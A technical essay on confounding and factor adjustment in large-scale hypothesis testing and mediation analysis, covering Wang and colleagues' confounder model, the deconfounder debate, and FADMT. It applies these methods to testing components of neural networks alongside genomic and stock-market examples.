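A latent factor that is unrelated to the exposure makes errors in different tests tend to occur together, but each test is still valid on its own. If the factor is also related to the exposure, it is a confounder. It then biases each test, and a larger sample only makes the false result look more certain.

Suppose a researcher collects one set of texts about men and another about nurses, and the texts about men happen to be longer. A component that responds only to length will differ between the two sets, as if it responded to the exposure.

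Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, describe this situation with two equations:

Y = Xβᵀ + ZΓᵀ + E

Z = Xαᵀ + W

Here Y is a table of measurements, such as activations, not the model's output. X holds the exposure for each row, and Z holds the latent factors. For component j, βⱼ is the effect of the exposure and γⱼ, a row of Γ, holds the factor loadings. E is the idiosyncratic noise. The new term is α, which measures how strongly the factors are related to the exposure, and W is the part of the factors unrelated to it. If α is zero, the factors only make the tests correlated, which is the problem FarmTest addresses.

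Substituting the second equation into the first shows that regressing column j on the exposure gives an estimate of βⱼ + γⱼ·α rather than the βⱼ the researcher wanted.

Suppose a component has β = 0 and loads on one factor, with a loading of 0.8 and α = 0.5. The exposure, W and the noise all have variance 1. The regression estimates an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, although the true effect is 0. The variance around the regression line is 0.8² + 1 = 1.64, so with 400 observations the standard error is √(1.64/400), or 0.064, and the z-score is about 6.2. With 1,600 observations it is about 12.5. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not protect against this false positive, because it assumes the p-values are valid.

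If the researcher could measure the factor and include it in the regression, the estimate would centre on zero, with a standard error of √(1.25/400), or 0.056. The 1.25 is 1 + α², the amount by which the factor's overlap with the exposure multiplies the variance of the estimate.

Matched prompts avoid much of this confounding. In a pair such as the nurse and man prompts, any property that is unaffected by the change of word has an α of zero. The risk is greater when the researcher compares texts from separate sources.

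Wang and colleagues treat the factors as artefacts. In one of their examples, the laboratory runs treated samples on one machine and control samples on another that gives lower readings. But if the exposure changes the factor, γⱼ·α is a real part of the exposure's effect on the component, and a researcher who wants the full effect should not subtract it.

### Separating the effect from the bias

Wang and colleagues first remove the exposure from every column by regression, which leaves only factors and noise. A factor analysis of what remains yields the loadings. The harder step is splitting each regression effect into βⱼ and γⱼ·α. With p components and r factors, there are p equations for p + r unknowns, so for any value of α, some set of effects βⱼ fits perfectly.

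Here are five components with one factor and no noise:

| Component | Loading | Regression effect | True effect if α = 0 | True effect if α = 0.5 | True effect if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| E | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last three columns fit the data equally well, and more observations would not distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues prove that either of two further assumptions is enough to determine which one is correct.

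One option is to use negative controls, which are components known in advance to have no effect of the kind being tested. If A is a negative control, its regression effect of 0.50 must be entirely bias, so α = 0.5, and the effects of the other components can be calculated from that. A control has to respond to the factor, since a component with a loading of zero carries no information about α. With r factors, the researcher needs at least r controls with linearly independent loadings. The controls also have to be genuine. If the researcher wrongly chose E, the estimate of α would be 0.75, the only real effect would disappear from the results, and four false ones would appear.

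Many microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, include around 30 such controls. RUV-4, a method by Gagnon-Bartsch, Jacob and Speed for removing unwanted variation, uses them to estimate α. In a network, token positions where the model computes nothing relevant to the behaviour might serve as controls.

The other assumption is that most effects are zero, though the researcher needn't know which. In the table, α = 0.5 leaves one component with an effect, and every other value leaves at least four. To see why this assumption determines α, suppose that two values of α each left more than half of the components without an effect. At least one component would then have no effect under either value. If its loading isn't zero, its regression effect determines α, so the two values must be the same. With several factors, nonzero effects must be slightly rarer,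 and every sufficiently large group of components must have loadings that determine all of α.

LEAPP, a method by Sun, Zhang and Owen, relies on this assumption. Wang and colleagues use a simpler version, which regresses the estimated effects on the loadings with a robust loss, much as FarmTest regresses column means. Like FarmTest, it fails when real effects are common and are correlated with the loadings.

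Valid p-values require more than a unique solution. For the robust regression, the theory also requires the sum of the absolute effects to be small compared with p/√n. Collecting more observations makes this requirement stricter, because standard errors shrink and a small error in α then matters more. When the conditions hold and the factors are strong, the estimates are asymptotically as precise as if the researcher had measured the factors.

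### How well the corrections work

Wang and colleagues simulated tables with 5,000 columns and 100 or 500 rows. About 5% of the columns had real effects, and the confounders accounted for half the variance of the exposure. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure set at 20%, unadjusted regression and surrogate variable analysis both had false discovery proportions far above 20%.

RUV-4 with 30 negative controls also exceeded the target. Its standard errors leave out the uncertainty from estimating α with so few controls. Wang and colleagues added the missing term, which brought RUV-4 back within the target but reduced its power somewhat. Their robust regression performed as expected from theory with 500 rows, but with 100 rows its p-values were slightly too small. Dividing the statistics by their typical spread corrected this but made the test a little conservative.

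They also analysed three sets of gene measurements. Two of these compared men with women, where the genes that differ should mostly lie on the X or Y chromosome or be related to them. This allows a rough check of the results that most real data don't. In a set of 31 samples, the unadjusted statistics centred on −1.8, although most genes should show no difference. Adjusting for 11 factors moved the centre to about −0.1 and raised the number of X and Y genes among the top 100 from 20 to 31. In a set of 84 samples, adjusting for 25 factors raised that number from 11 to 27. The ranking improved in both cases, but most of the top 100 genes still lay on other chromosomes.

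The same estimates can be used to test for confounding. If α is zero, n times the sum of its squared estimates approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom. In the worked case, this statistic would be around 400 × 0.5² = 100, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The test gave strong evidence of confounding in all three gene datasets, but the result depends on the number of factors included. For the 84 samples, the p-value was 0.74 with one factor and about one in a million with 25. With too few factors, the test can therefore miss severe confounding. It also requires the assumption about controls or sparse effects, because it uses an estimate of α.

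### The deconfounder

Using regression to study the link from a component to the output raises a separate confounding problem. A hidden property of the prompt may affect both the component and the output, making them correlated even if the component has no effect on the output.

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposes the deconfounder, a general method for problems with many possible causes and one outcome. The paper's main case study estimates how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Big-budget films can hire certain actors and also tend to earn more, so the budget is a confounder. The deconfounder fits a factor model to the casts and checks how well the model predicts held-out data. It then computes a factor value for each film from its cast and includes this "substitute confounder" when estimating the actors' effect on revenue.

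The reasoning is that a confounder that influences several causes makes them correlated, and this correlation is evidence of the confounder even if nobody measured it. A confounder that influences only one cause produces no such correlation, so the method assumes that the researcher has measured every confounder of this kind. Wang and Blei argued that this assumption is weaker than the classical one, which requires every confounder to be measured. They left control of the false discovery rate as an open question.

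*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two counterexamples showing that these assumptions do not determine the effects. In the first, where all relationships are linear, the correlations among the causes reveal the relative loadings but not how strongly the confounder affects the outcome, so there is again one unknown too many. In a numerical illustration, the same data were compatible with effects of the opposite sign and with effects almost twice their true size. Adding more causes need not narrow this range.

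In D'Amour's second counterexample, the confounder is binary and the data uniquely determine the factor model. If half of the cases with a particular combination of causes have the confounder and half have a positive outcome, the confounder could fully determine the outcome or be unrelated to it. The observed data would be the same either way, because nobody observes which cases have the confounder.

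With enough causes, the researcher may infer the confounder almost exactly. But then each combination of causes occurs with only one value of the confounder, which statisticians call a failure of overlap. If a film's budget can be inferred from its cast, there is no cheap film with the same cast to compare with an expensive one. In a later *Comment* (2019), D'Amour traces this to using the same causes both to measure the confounder and as the treatments under study. An assumption about the form of the outcome equation can restore a unique answer. D'Amour considers this risky, because the data cannot fully test the assumption and the usual uncertainty estimates do not account for the possibility that it is wrong.

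### Objections and replies

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, argued that the premise is wrong because a factor can account for all the correlation among the causes without accounting for what links them to the outcome. Their *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) gives a short example. Two causes are independent coin flips, and a third variable, the outcome a case would have under a given treatment, is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Because the causes are already independent, an unrelated coin flip qualifies as a substitute confounder. Yet the two causes together determine the third variable, so the confounding is complete.

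They also objected to the requirement that the causes not affect one another, citing neurons that make other neurons fire. If one cause affects another through an intermediate variable, a factor that removes their correlation has to absorb that variable. Adjusting for the factor can then remove part of the first cause's real effect.

Wang and Blei (2019) replied, in a paper also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, that the premise is correct if the causes determine the substitute confounder exactly. They agreed that researchers should not use the method when causes affect one another, as in a time series. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), they pointed out that the unrelated coin does not meet the requirement because it can't be computed from the causes. They also described the method as "not a turnkey solution to causal inference".

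Ogburn and colleagues then accepted that the clarified assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but argued that these assumptions invalidate the original theorems. If the causes determine the confounder, each combination of causes allows only one confounder value, but some of the theorems' formulas use the expected outcome for a combination paired with a different value. This is like asking for the expected outcome when a cause equals 1 and its square equals 10.

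Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) prove in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models to adjust for multiple cause confounding* that, under the deconfounder's assumptions, a sufficiently flexible regression on the causes alone is also unbiased in the limit. Those assumptions require every confounder to affect an unlimited number of causes strongly enough. The substitute confounder is computed from the causes, so it adds no information to them. In a linear model it is an exact combination of the causes, so a regression that includes both has no unique solution without a penalty or added noise.

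In repeats of all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, neither method was consistently better. In the film data, both gave an estimate of $15.5 billion for the revenue due to the comics writer Stan Lee, who appears in Marvel films for about 200 seconds in total. Adjusting for the measured budget gave far more reasonable results.

Grimmer and colleagues also analysed a version that regresses the outcome on the substitute confounder and only a few of the causes. Geneticists often use it to test one cause at a time, and it is the version closest to testing components one by one. Its estimates generally stay biased even with unlimited data and unlimited causes. With one factor and equal loadings, their formula implies that the bias in one cause's estimated effect equals the average effect of all the others. If 20 of 1,000 components have an effect of 1, every component with no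 real effect appears to have an effect of about 0.02. If half of the components have an effect of 1, that false effect rises to about 0.5. This version is therefore safest when real effects are rare, or when they are unrelated to the loadings and cancel out.

### Which objections apply inside a network

The overlap objection is much weaker when the researcher tests whether the exposure changes each component and computes the factor from the components' activations. The treatment is then the exposure, which is not used to compute the loadings, and prompts with the same factor value can still differ in exposure. The researcher still needs negative controls or sparse effects to resolve the ambiguity found in both D'Amour's linear example and the table of five components.

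The objection about causes that affect one another also applies here. In a transformer, random variation in an early component spreads to the later components that use its output, and factor analysis may treat the resulting correlation as a latent factor. If the exposure changes the early component, the resulting effect on the later ones follows the same loadings, so the adjustment may remove it. Checking the model's fit may not show whether this has happened. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, note that causal relationships among the treatments can make a factor model fit badly, so a poor fit need not mean that there is another confounder.

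All the objections apply if the researcher instead regresses the output on recorded activations and on a factor computed from them. The factor adds no information when the regression includes every component, and if components are tested one at a time, the estimate for each can include the effects of the others.

Patching and ablation avoid this problem because the researcher sets the component's value, so a hidden property of the prompt can no longer affect both the component and the output. Factors in the resulting effect table can still make the tests correlated.

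For researchers who cannot intervene, D'Amour recommends measuring proxy variables, also called negative controls, which respond to the confounder but have no causal link to the outcome or the causes. In a simulation with 15,000 data points, a weak penalty in the fitting procedure could move the estimate anywhere in the range the data allowed. After D'Amour added two proxies, the penalty had little influence, although the estimates still varied considerably.

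*Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and Ogburn, 2020) offers a choice that closely resembles the one in Wang and colleagues' paper. The researcher either finds auxiliary variables with no causal link to the outcome, or assumes that at least half of the confounded treatments have no effect, without having to know which. For data that record many sequences of decisions, *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead lets the number of unmeasured confounders grow only with the number of sequences plus the number of time steps. The confounders then no longer have to be exact functions of the actions, a requirement that caused the overlap problem.

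### Mediators that share a confounder with the outcome

Shuai, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the idea of a substitute confounder to mediation in *Mediation analysis with unmeasured confounding between parallel mediators and outcome*. In their setting, an exposure affects many candidate mediators, some of which affect the outcome, and an unmeasured variable U affects both the mediators and the outcome. Their method has four steps.

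1. Regress each mediator on the exposure and on any measured background variables, and keep the residuals.
2. Run a factor analysis on the residuals and compute L, the best linear prediction of U from them.
3. Regress the outcome on the exposure, the background variables, all the mediators and L. A penalty called the adaptive lasso sets the coefficients of weak mediators to exactly zero.
4. Test whether the exposure affects each mediator that survives.

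L recovers only part of U. Under the model, the rest is uncorrelated with the mediators, so it does not bias their coefficients.

Since L comes from the mediators, the collinearity that Grimmer and colleagues described threatens here too. Shuai and colleagues escape it by requiring at least one mediator to respond to the exposure or a background variable in a non-linear way. In their example, three mediators respond equally to the exposure X, to a background variable C and to U, and the first also responds to the product XC. The prediction is then

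L = (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ − 3X − 3C − XC)/4

The XC term keeps L from being an exact combination of variables already in the regression, provided that XC does not also appear in the outcome equation. Leaving XC out of that equation is an assumption about functional form, of the kind D'Amour warned about. Shuai and colleagues can add some non-linear terms to the outcome equation, but the mediators must still vary in ways that the equation does not include.

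The method also needs each hidden confounder to affect at least three mediators. The simulations had 100 to 300 mediators. U influenced ten of them, and five of those ten affected the outcome. Under strong confounding, an adaptive lasso without L found all five real mediators but also selected about five false ones, the same number as the mediators that U influenced but that did not affect the outcome. With L, the number of false selections fell to nearly zero in larger samples. Under weak confounding, both methods selected almost no false mediators. The simulated data contained the non-linear responses that the method requires.

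Finally, the mediators must be parallel, meaning that none affects another. Attention heads within one transformer layer meet this condition in a single forward pass, because none takes another's output as input. Heads in earlier layers affect heads in later ones, so a search across the whole network would violate the assumption even if the factor model fitted each layer well.

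## Testing mediation with factor adjustment

A mediator needs both a first link, from the exposure to the component (of size a), and a second link, from the component to the output (of size b). Statisticians call the hypothesis that ab = 0 a composite null, because it holds in three different cases:

| Case | Exposure changes component | Component changes output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first link | yes | no | A neuron that responds to "man" but has no effect downstream |
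| Only the second link | no | yes | A head that pushes towards "he" whatever the subject |
| Neither link | no | no | A neuron that responds only to text in another language |

The chance of a false positive differs between these cases, and the researcher doesn't know which one applies to a given component.

### The joint significance test

An old approach, Sobel's test, divides the estimated product ab by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) show in *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing for Causal Mediation Effects* that when both links are missing, this statistic has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, however large the sample. The usual 5% cut-off of 1.96 is then nearly four standard deviations from zero, so the test reports about one in 11,000 such components instead of one in 20.

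The joint significance test, or MaxP test, computes a p-value for each link and keeps the larger one. A component passes a cut-off t only if both links do. Liu and colleagues prove that this test finds everything that Sobel's test finds, and more.

It is still too strict for components with neither link. If only one link is missing, its p-value falls below t with probability t. With a large sample, the existing link's p-value almost always falls below t too, so the component passes with probability close to t. If both links are missing, both p-values have to fall below t by chance. The two p-values are independent, so the probability is t × t, or t², as *Efficient Adaptive Joint Significance Test and Sobel-Type Confidence Interval for Mediation Effect* (Zhang, 2023) shows. At a cut-off of 0.05, that is 0.0025.

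The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure overestimates the number of false reports because it allows for one with probability t from every component. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 components have neither link, 80 have only the first, and 20 are mediators that always pass. At a cut-off of 0.01, the procedure allows for 10 false reports, but the expected number is 900 × 0.0001 + 80 × 0.01, or 0.89.

Benjamini-Hochberg has to lower the cut-off to about 0.002 to keep its estimate of the false share at 10%. A researcher who knew how many components were in each case could use 0.022, so Benjamini-Hochberg needlessly misses any mediator whose larger p-value lies between the two cut-offs. Mediators are already hard to detect because both links have to pass. If each link independently has an 80% chance of passing, the mediator has a 64% chance of being detected.

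### Counting the cases separately

With a single component, there is little to indicate which case applies. With thousands, the researcher can estimate how common each case is. Dai, Stanford and LeBlanc (2022), in *A Multiple-Testing Procedure for High-Dimensional Mediation Hypotheses*, estimate the three shares and combine the corresponding distributions into one mixture. In its simplest form, the expected number of false reports among p components is

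p × [π₀₀t² + (π₁₀ + π₀₁)t]

where π₀₀ is the share of components with neither link, π₁₀ the share with only the first, and π₀₁ the share with only the second. This treats any link that exists as certain to pass, so it errs on the side of caution.

The correction makes the list longer without changing the ranking. With the correction, most of the false reports come from components with only one link. At the cut-off of 0.022 in the example, the 900 components with neither link produce about 0.4 false reports, and the 80 with only the first link produce about 1.8.

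Liu and colleagues use the shares differently. Their Divide-Aggregate Composite-null Test (DACT) gives each component three p-values, one for each case. If only the second link exists, the first link's p-value is the right one, and vice versa. If neither exists, the right p-value is the square of the larger one. DACT averages the three, weighted by the estimated share of each case among non-mediators. Suppose the weights are 90% for neither link and 5% for each single link. A component with p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 then scores

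0.05 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.03² ≈ 0.0028

where the joint significance test would give 0.03.

The average can mislead for components in the rarer cases. With the same weights, a component with a very strong first link and no second link scores below 0.01 in about 8% of studies. Liu and colleagues follow Efron in recalibrating the scores against the bulk of all components. This can correct the overall error rate, but it doesn't change the ranking, so components with one strong link keep their advantage.

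DACT also estimates the share of components with neither link by multiplying the share without the first link by the share without the second. This is correct only if having one link makes a component no more or less likely to have the other. Liu and colleagues infer this because the estimates of the two links are statistically independent in their model. But independent estimation errors do not imply that the links occur independently. In a trained network, the components that respond to a property of the text may well be the ones that use it to affect the output.

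In simulations with 100,000 pairs of test statistics at a time, *Testing a Large Number of Composite Null Hypotheses* (2023) found that existing methods controlled the FDR when no component was a mediator, and that most were conservative. DACT performed well when mediation effects were rare and weak, the setting Liu and colleagues designed it for.

A researcher with only a few components cannot estimate the shares, so Zhang proposes a rule that tests each component separately. If both of a component's test statistics are smaller than √n/log(n), where n is the number of observations, the rule treats the component as having neither link and squares the larger p-value. The error rate is correct in the limit but can be too high in real samples. With 1,000 observations, the threshold is about 4.6. If a component has no second link and its first link typically gives a statistic of 3, both statistics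 are usually below the threshold. The component then passes at the 5% level whenever its second p-value is below √0.05, or about 0.22, so its false positive rate is over 20%.

### Factor-Adjusted Debiased Mediation Testing

The mixture correction deals with the composite null but does not remove the correlation between components. Shi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, combine it with factor adjustment. Their method, Factor-Adjusted Debiased Mediation Testing (FADMT), starts from three equations:

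Mᵢⱼ = aⱼXᵢ + rᵢⱼ

rᵢⱼ = λⱼ·fᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Yᵢ = cXᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼMᵢⱼ + ξᵢ

Xᵢ is the exposure for observation i, Mᵢⱼ is the activation of component j, and Yᵢ is the output. The residual rᵢⱼ is the part of the activation that the exposure does not explain. It consists of latent factors fᵢ with loadings λⱼ, and an idiosyncratic part uᵢⱼ. The direct effect is c, and ξᵢ is noise in the output.

FarmTest estimates factors from the measurements, while FADMT uses the residuals, which the analyst has to estimate first. The procedure has six steps.

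1. Regress each component on the exposure by ordinary least squares. This gives an estimate of aⱼ, a p-value for the first link, and the residuals.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the table of residuals. The leading K components are the estimated factors, and what remains is the estimated idiosyncratic part ûᵢⱼ. To choose K, sort the eigenvalues and find the place where one exceeds the next by the largest ratio.
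3. Regress the output on the exposure, the factors and all the idiosyncratic parts, using the lasso. The lasso minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to Σ|bⱼ|, which sets most of the bⱼ to exactly zero. The exposure and the factors carry no penalty.
4. Correct the bias that the penalty causes. Writing Û for the table of idiosyncratic parts, Y for the outputs and b̂ for the lasso estimates, the corrected estimates are b̂ + (1/n) Ω Ûᵀ(Y − Ûb̂).
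5. Divide each corrected estimate by its standard error to obtain a p-value for the second link. Keep the larger of the component's two p-values.
6. Estimate the FDP at each possible cut-off t, and use the largest t at which the estimate does not exceed the target q.

Step 3 can replace activations with idiosyncratic parts because the model is linear. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

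Yᵢ = (c + Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ)Xᵢ + (Σⱼ bⱼλⱼ)·fᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼuᵢⱼ + ξᵢ

The coefficient of uᵢⱼ is the same bⱼ as before. The analyst can ignore the coefficients of the exposure and the factors. If a factor also affects the output directly, its coefficient absorbs that effect, which gives some protection against the kind of confounding that the deconfounder addresses.

Step 4 is necessary because the lasso shrinks its estimates towards zero and drops small effects, so the estimates are not normally distributed around the true values. The correction for component j depends on whether the part of the output that the selected components leave unexplained still varies with j. The matrix Ω adjusts for the correlation between j and other components, so that their effects are not attributed to j. Shi and colleagues construct Ω either with the nodewise lasso, which regresses each idiosyncratic part on all the others,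 or with convex optimisation, which finds the weights that give the smallest variance while keeping the bias within a set limit.

For step 6, Shi and colleagues simplify the mixture formula. They use Storey's method on the first-link p-values to estimate π̂, the share of components with no first link, and then compute

estimated FDP = p × [π̂t² + (1 − π̂)t] / R(t)

where R(t) is the number of components that pass. In the example with 1,000 components, π̂ would be about 0.9 and the cut-off at q = 10% about 0.019, close to the 0.022 available to someone who knew the true shares.

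This formula has no separate term for components with only the second link. It includes them in π̂ because they lack the first link, and assigns each a probability of t² of passing. But their actual probability is close to t if the second link is strong.

### What the assumptions demand

Shi and colleagues prove that the FDP stays at or below the target in the limit as the numbers of observations and components both grow. The theorem requires pervasive factors and weakly correlated idiosyncratic parts, as FarmTest does. It also requires that no idiosyncratic part is nearly a combination of the others. The observations must be independent, and extreme values must be about as rare as in a normal distribution, because FADMT has no counterpart to FarmTest's robust loss. The proof also assumes that the noise in the output is normally distributed.

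The residuals must be independent of the exposure. If the factors vary with the exposure, the regressions in step 1 have the bias γⱼ·α from Wang and colleagues' model of confounding, and no later step removes it.

The theorem allows only a few components to have a second link. Their number, plus the number of factors, plus one, must be small compared with √n/(log p × log n). This quantity is about 0.5 for 300 observations (n) and 500 components (p), and about 8 for a million prompts and 10,000 components. These values show how slowly the permitted number grows with the amount of data, but they are not hard bounds, because the theorem is asymptotic and does not specify the constants.

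This sparsity is also needed to determine the bⱼ. Principal component analysis makes every row of Û orthogonal to the estimated loadings, so adding any multiple of a factor's loadings to the bⱼ does not change the fit. The data alone therefore do not determine the bⱼ, just as they did not determine the effects in the earlier table of five components. In both cases, the answer comes from assuming that most effects are zero. The lasso penalty favours a few large coefficients over a small shift in all of them.

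Components with only the second link must be a vanishing share of the total. Shi and colleagues derive this from sparsity, since if few components affect the output at all, few can affect it without responding to the exposure. But such components can be common in data analysed with Dai's method. In *HDMT*, a guide to the software, Dai and Wang (2022) analyse a sample of methylation sites (places where a chemical tag can attach to DNA) from prostate tumours, and estimate that 50% have neither link, 43% have only the second and 3% have only the first. The two methods define the second link differently. Dai and Wang test each site separately, so a site can appear to have the second link because it is correlated with one that does. FADMT tests all components in one regression, so it should find fewer with only the second link.

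The last assumption is that, among components with no first link, the share with first-link p-values below t approaches t as the number of components grows. Shi and colleagues write that strong pervasive factors are compatible with this, which seems wrong for a single study. In any sample, the exposure and a factor have some chance correlation, which shifts the first-link estimates of all the components that load on the factor. This is the variable W from the earlier example, and adding components does not remove it.

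The problem is large in one of Shi and colleagues' own simulation designs, where every pair of residuals has a correlation of 0.8. If the chance correlation between factor and exposure is zero, almost no components without a first link have a first-link p-value below 0.05. If it is two standard errors from zero, about 35% of them do. The average over studies is the intended 5%, but few individual studies are close to it. Factor adjustment doesn't fix this because FADMT applies it only to the second link. In Shi and colleagues' simulations, the first-link results are identical with and without adjustment.

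The damage is limited as long as nearly all non-mediators lack a second link, because they must still pass the second-link test, in which the factors no longer cause correlated errors. Only the unadjusted first-link test guards against reporting a component that has just the second link, so the bursts of false reports could return if such components were common. The estimate π̂ is also affected. It would be about 0.87 in this design with a fixed level of 0.5 in Storey's method and no chance correlation, although the true share is 0.5. Shi and colleagues choose the level by resampling, which tends to favour lower and therefore safer estimates.

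### The simulations

Shi and colleagues simulated studies with 300 observations and 500 components. The exposure affects the first 250 components, with a = 0.5, and the first ten of these also affect the output, with b = 0.5. This gives ten mediators, 240 components linked only to the exposure, and 250 linked to neither the exposure nor the output. The target FDR is 0.1, and each result is an average over 200 runs. The unadjusted version uses the same debiased tests and cut-off rule but leaves out the factor adjustment.

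The five designs differ only in how the residuals are correlated. Each cell gives the FDR, followed by the power:

| Residuals | FADMT, nodewise | FADMT, convex | Unadjusted, nodewise | Unadjusted, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.8 between neighbours, fading with distance | 0.057 / 0.947 | 0.073 / 0.971 | 0.092 / 1.000 | 0.310 / 1.000 |
| Three latent factors | 0.071 / 0.996 | 0.095 / 0.996 | 0.111 / 0.996 | 0.321 / 0.996 |
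| Correlation 0.8 between all pairs | 0.075 / 0.997 | 0.097 / 1.000 | 0.204 / 1.000 | 0.642 / 1.000 |
| Correlation that fades very slowly with distance | 0.071 / 1.000 | 0.075 / 1.000 | 0.092 / 1.000 | 0.173 / 1.000 |
| Independent | 0.065 / 0.915 | 0.085 / 0.952 | 0.162 / 1.000 | 0.150 / 1.000 |

FADMT kept the false discovery rate below the target in every design, including those that do not follow a factor model with a few pervasive factors. It also did so with weaker effects of 0.3 and 0.4. Two earlier methods, HIMA and HIMA2, often exceeded the target when the residuals had three factors or equal correlations.

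The unadjusted version does worst when all pairs have a correlation of 0.8, where nearly two thirds of its reports are false with convex optimisation. Shi and colleagues suggest that strong correlation makes the optimisation hard to solve accurately. When the optimisation has no solution for a component, they replace Ω with the identity matrix, which leaves the correlations in place and may add to the false reports.

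When the residuals are independent, adjustment lowers power slightly, from 1.000 to 0.915 or 0.952. The rule for choosing K always picks at least one factor, so FADMT subtracts one even when none exists.

None of the designs contains a component with only the second link, so the simulations cannot show how well the simplified formula works for such components. The results are also averages over runs, so they show that the FDR was under control but not how often a single study had a much higher FDP.

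### Why the unadjusted version fails with independent residuals

In the last row of the table, the residuals are independent, so there are no latent factors to adjust for, yet the unadjusted version still has an FDR of 0.162 or 0.150. Dependence among the residuals therefore cannot explain all of the inflation that FADMT removes.

The exposure itself might be the cause. It moves 250 components together, so any two of them have a correlation of 0.2 even if their residuals are independent. The covariance matrix of the raw activations then has one eigenvalue of 63.5 and 499 eigenvalues of 1, as if there were a strong latent factor. FADMT subtracts the exposure's contribution in step 1, before it looks for factors. If the unadjusted version uses raw activations, this shared variation remains in its data.

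If this explanation were sufficient, the FDR should exceed the target in all five designs, because the exposure moves the same 250 components by the same amount in each. But with the nodewise lasso, the FDR stays within the target, at 0.092, both when correlation fades with distance and when it fades very slowly. The exposure's shared effect therefore does not explain the excess on its own, though it may contribute in combination with something else, such as bias that the lasso correction fails to remove.

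With independent residuals, the unadjusted second-link tests reject 4.7% or 4.4% of true nulls at the 5% level, but these rates do not show whether the tests reject too often at smaller cut-offs. With ten mediators and a target of 0.1, the relevant cut-off is only about 0.005. An FDR of 0.16 requires the tests to reject true nulls there about 1.7 times as often as they should. In the design with three factors, Shi and colleagues found that the unadjusted tests can produce too many very small p-values for components that the exposure moves, especially with convex optimisation. This fits the explanation, but that design also has latent factors.

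Shi and colleagues do not report a version that removes only the exposure from the components and leaves the factors in. That version would separate the effect of removing the exposure from the effect of removing the factors. Without it, part of the improvement credited to factor adjustment may come from an ordinary regression on the exposure, which the researcher already knows.

### Breast cancer and the stock market

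Shi and colleagues first applied FADMT to 811 breast cancer patients. The exposure was age at diagnosis, and the outcome was the activity of MKI67, a gene that indicates how fast cells are dividing. The candidate mediators were 299,813 methylation sites, of which they kept the 1,000 with the largest product of two correlations, one between age and the site and one between the site and the outcome. At a target of 10%, FADMT reported three of the 1,000.

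The result is hard to check because nobody knows which sites mediate the effect of age. The biological explanations offer less support than they seem to. For two of the three sites, Shi and colleagues explain the finding by methylation that falls with age, but their table of estimates shows it rising. The estimated effect of methylation on the outcome also has the opposite sign to the one in their explanation, so the product of the two effects has the stated sign even though the proposed mechanism does not match the data.

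Two mediation analyses of the same dataset can find entirely different mediators. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis for Selecting DNA Methylation Loci*, describe two earlier analyses of a dataset on childhood trauma and the stress hormone cortisol. One tested 385,882 DNA methylation sites separately and found three mediators. The other used a different method and found five, none of which were among the first three. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because neither analysis considered all the sites jointly.

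The second application concerns a 2014 programme that let foreign investors buy certain Shanghai stocks through Hong Kong. Shi and colleagues matched 129 stocks in the programme with 129 similar stocks outside it, giving 258 observations. The outcome was the change in each firm's own volatility after subtracting market-wide movements. The candidate mediators were 316 accounting and valuation indicators. FADMT reported seven, including return on equity, earnings per share and liabilities per share. The programme's total effect was uncertain, with a p-value of 0.062.

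All seven findings depend on the mixture correction. The largest of their p-values is 0.0067, so plain Benjamini-Hochberg would estimate the false share at 316 × 0.0067/7, or 30%, and report none of the seven. The published figures imply that π̂ was about 71%, which reduces the estimate to 8.8%, just under the 10% limit. If just 13 of the 316 indicators had a strong second link and no first link, a correct count would raise the estimate to the limit.

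### Screening and testing on the same data

The breast cancer study used data from the same 811 patients to choose which 1,000 sites to keep and to compute the p-values for those sites. Shi and colleagues justify the screening with a theorem that it retains the real mediators under certain conditions. The theorem does not cover how screening affects the p-values of the non-mediators that pass it, and FDR control depends on those p-values.

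Suppose that none of the 299,813 sites has either link and that the sites are independent. The 1,000 sites with the largest products are then those where both correlations are large by chance. If the researcher tests the links with the same two correlations, about 570 of the 1,000 have both p-values below 0.05, compared with two or three in 1,000 without selection. Almost none of the selected sites has a large first-link p-value, so π̂ is close to zero, and the formula gives an estimate of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false reports. The estimated FDP is about 9%, although every report is false.

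FADMT is less exposed than this example because its second-link p-value comes from a regression on all the screened sites and the factors, so it can differ a good deal from the simple correlation used in screening. This is probably why the study reported three sites rather than hundreds. The first-link p-value is still exposed, because it measures almost the same correlation as the screening did.

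The selection may have affected the published results. The adjusted p-values of the second and third sites imply that π̂ was about zero, as if every screened site responded to age. Perhaps nearly all of them do, but screening would also produce an estimate near zero from chance correlations. In either case, the mixture correction had no effect, and the method behaved like plain Benjamini-Hochberg on 1,000 sites. Liu and colleagues warn of a related problem with DACT, which is that components with one link may no longer be rare among markers that have already been screened.

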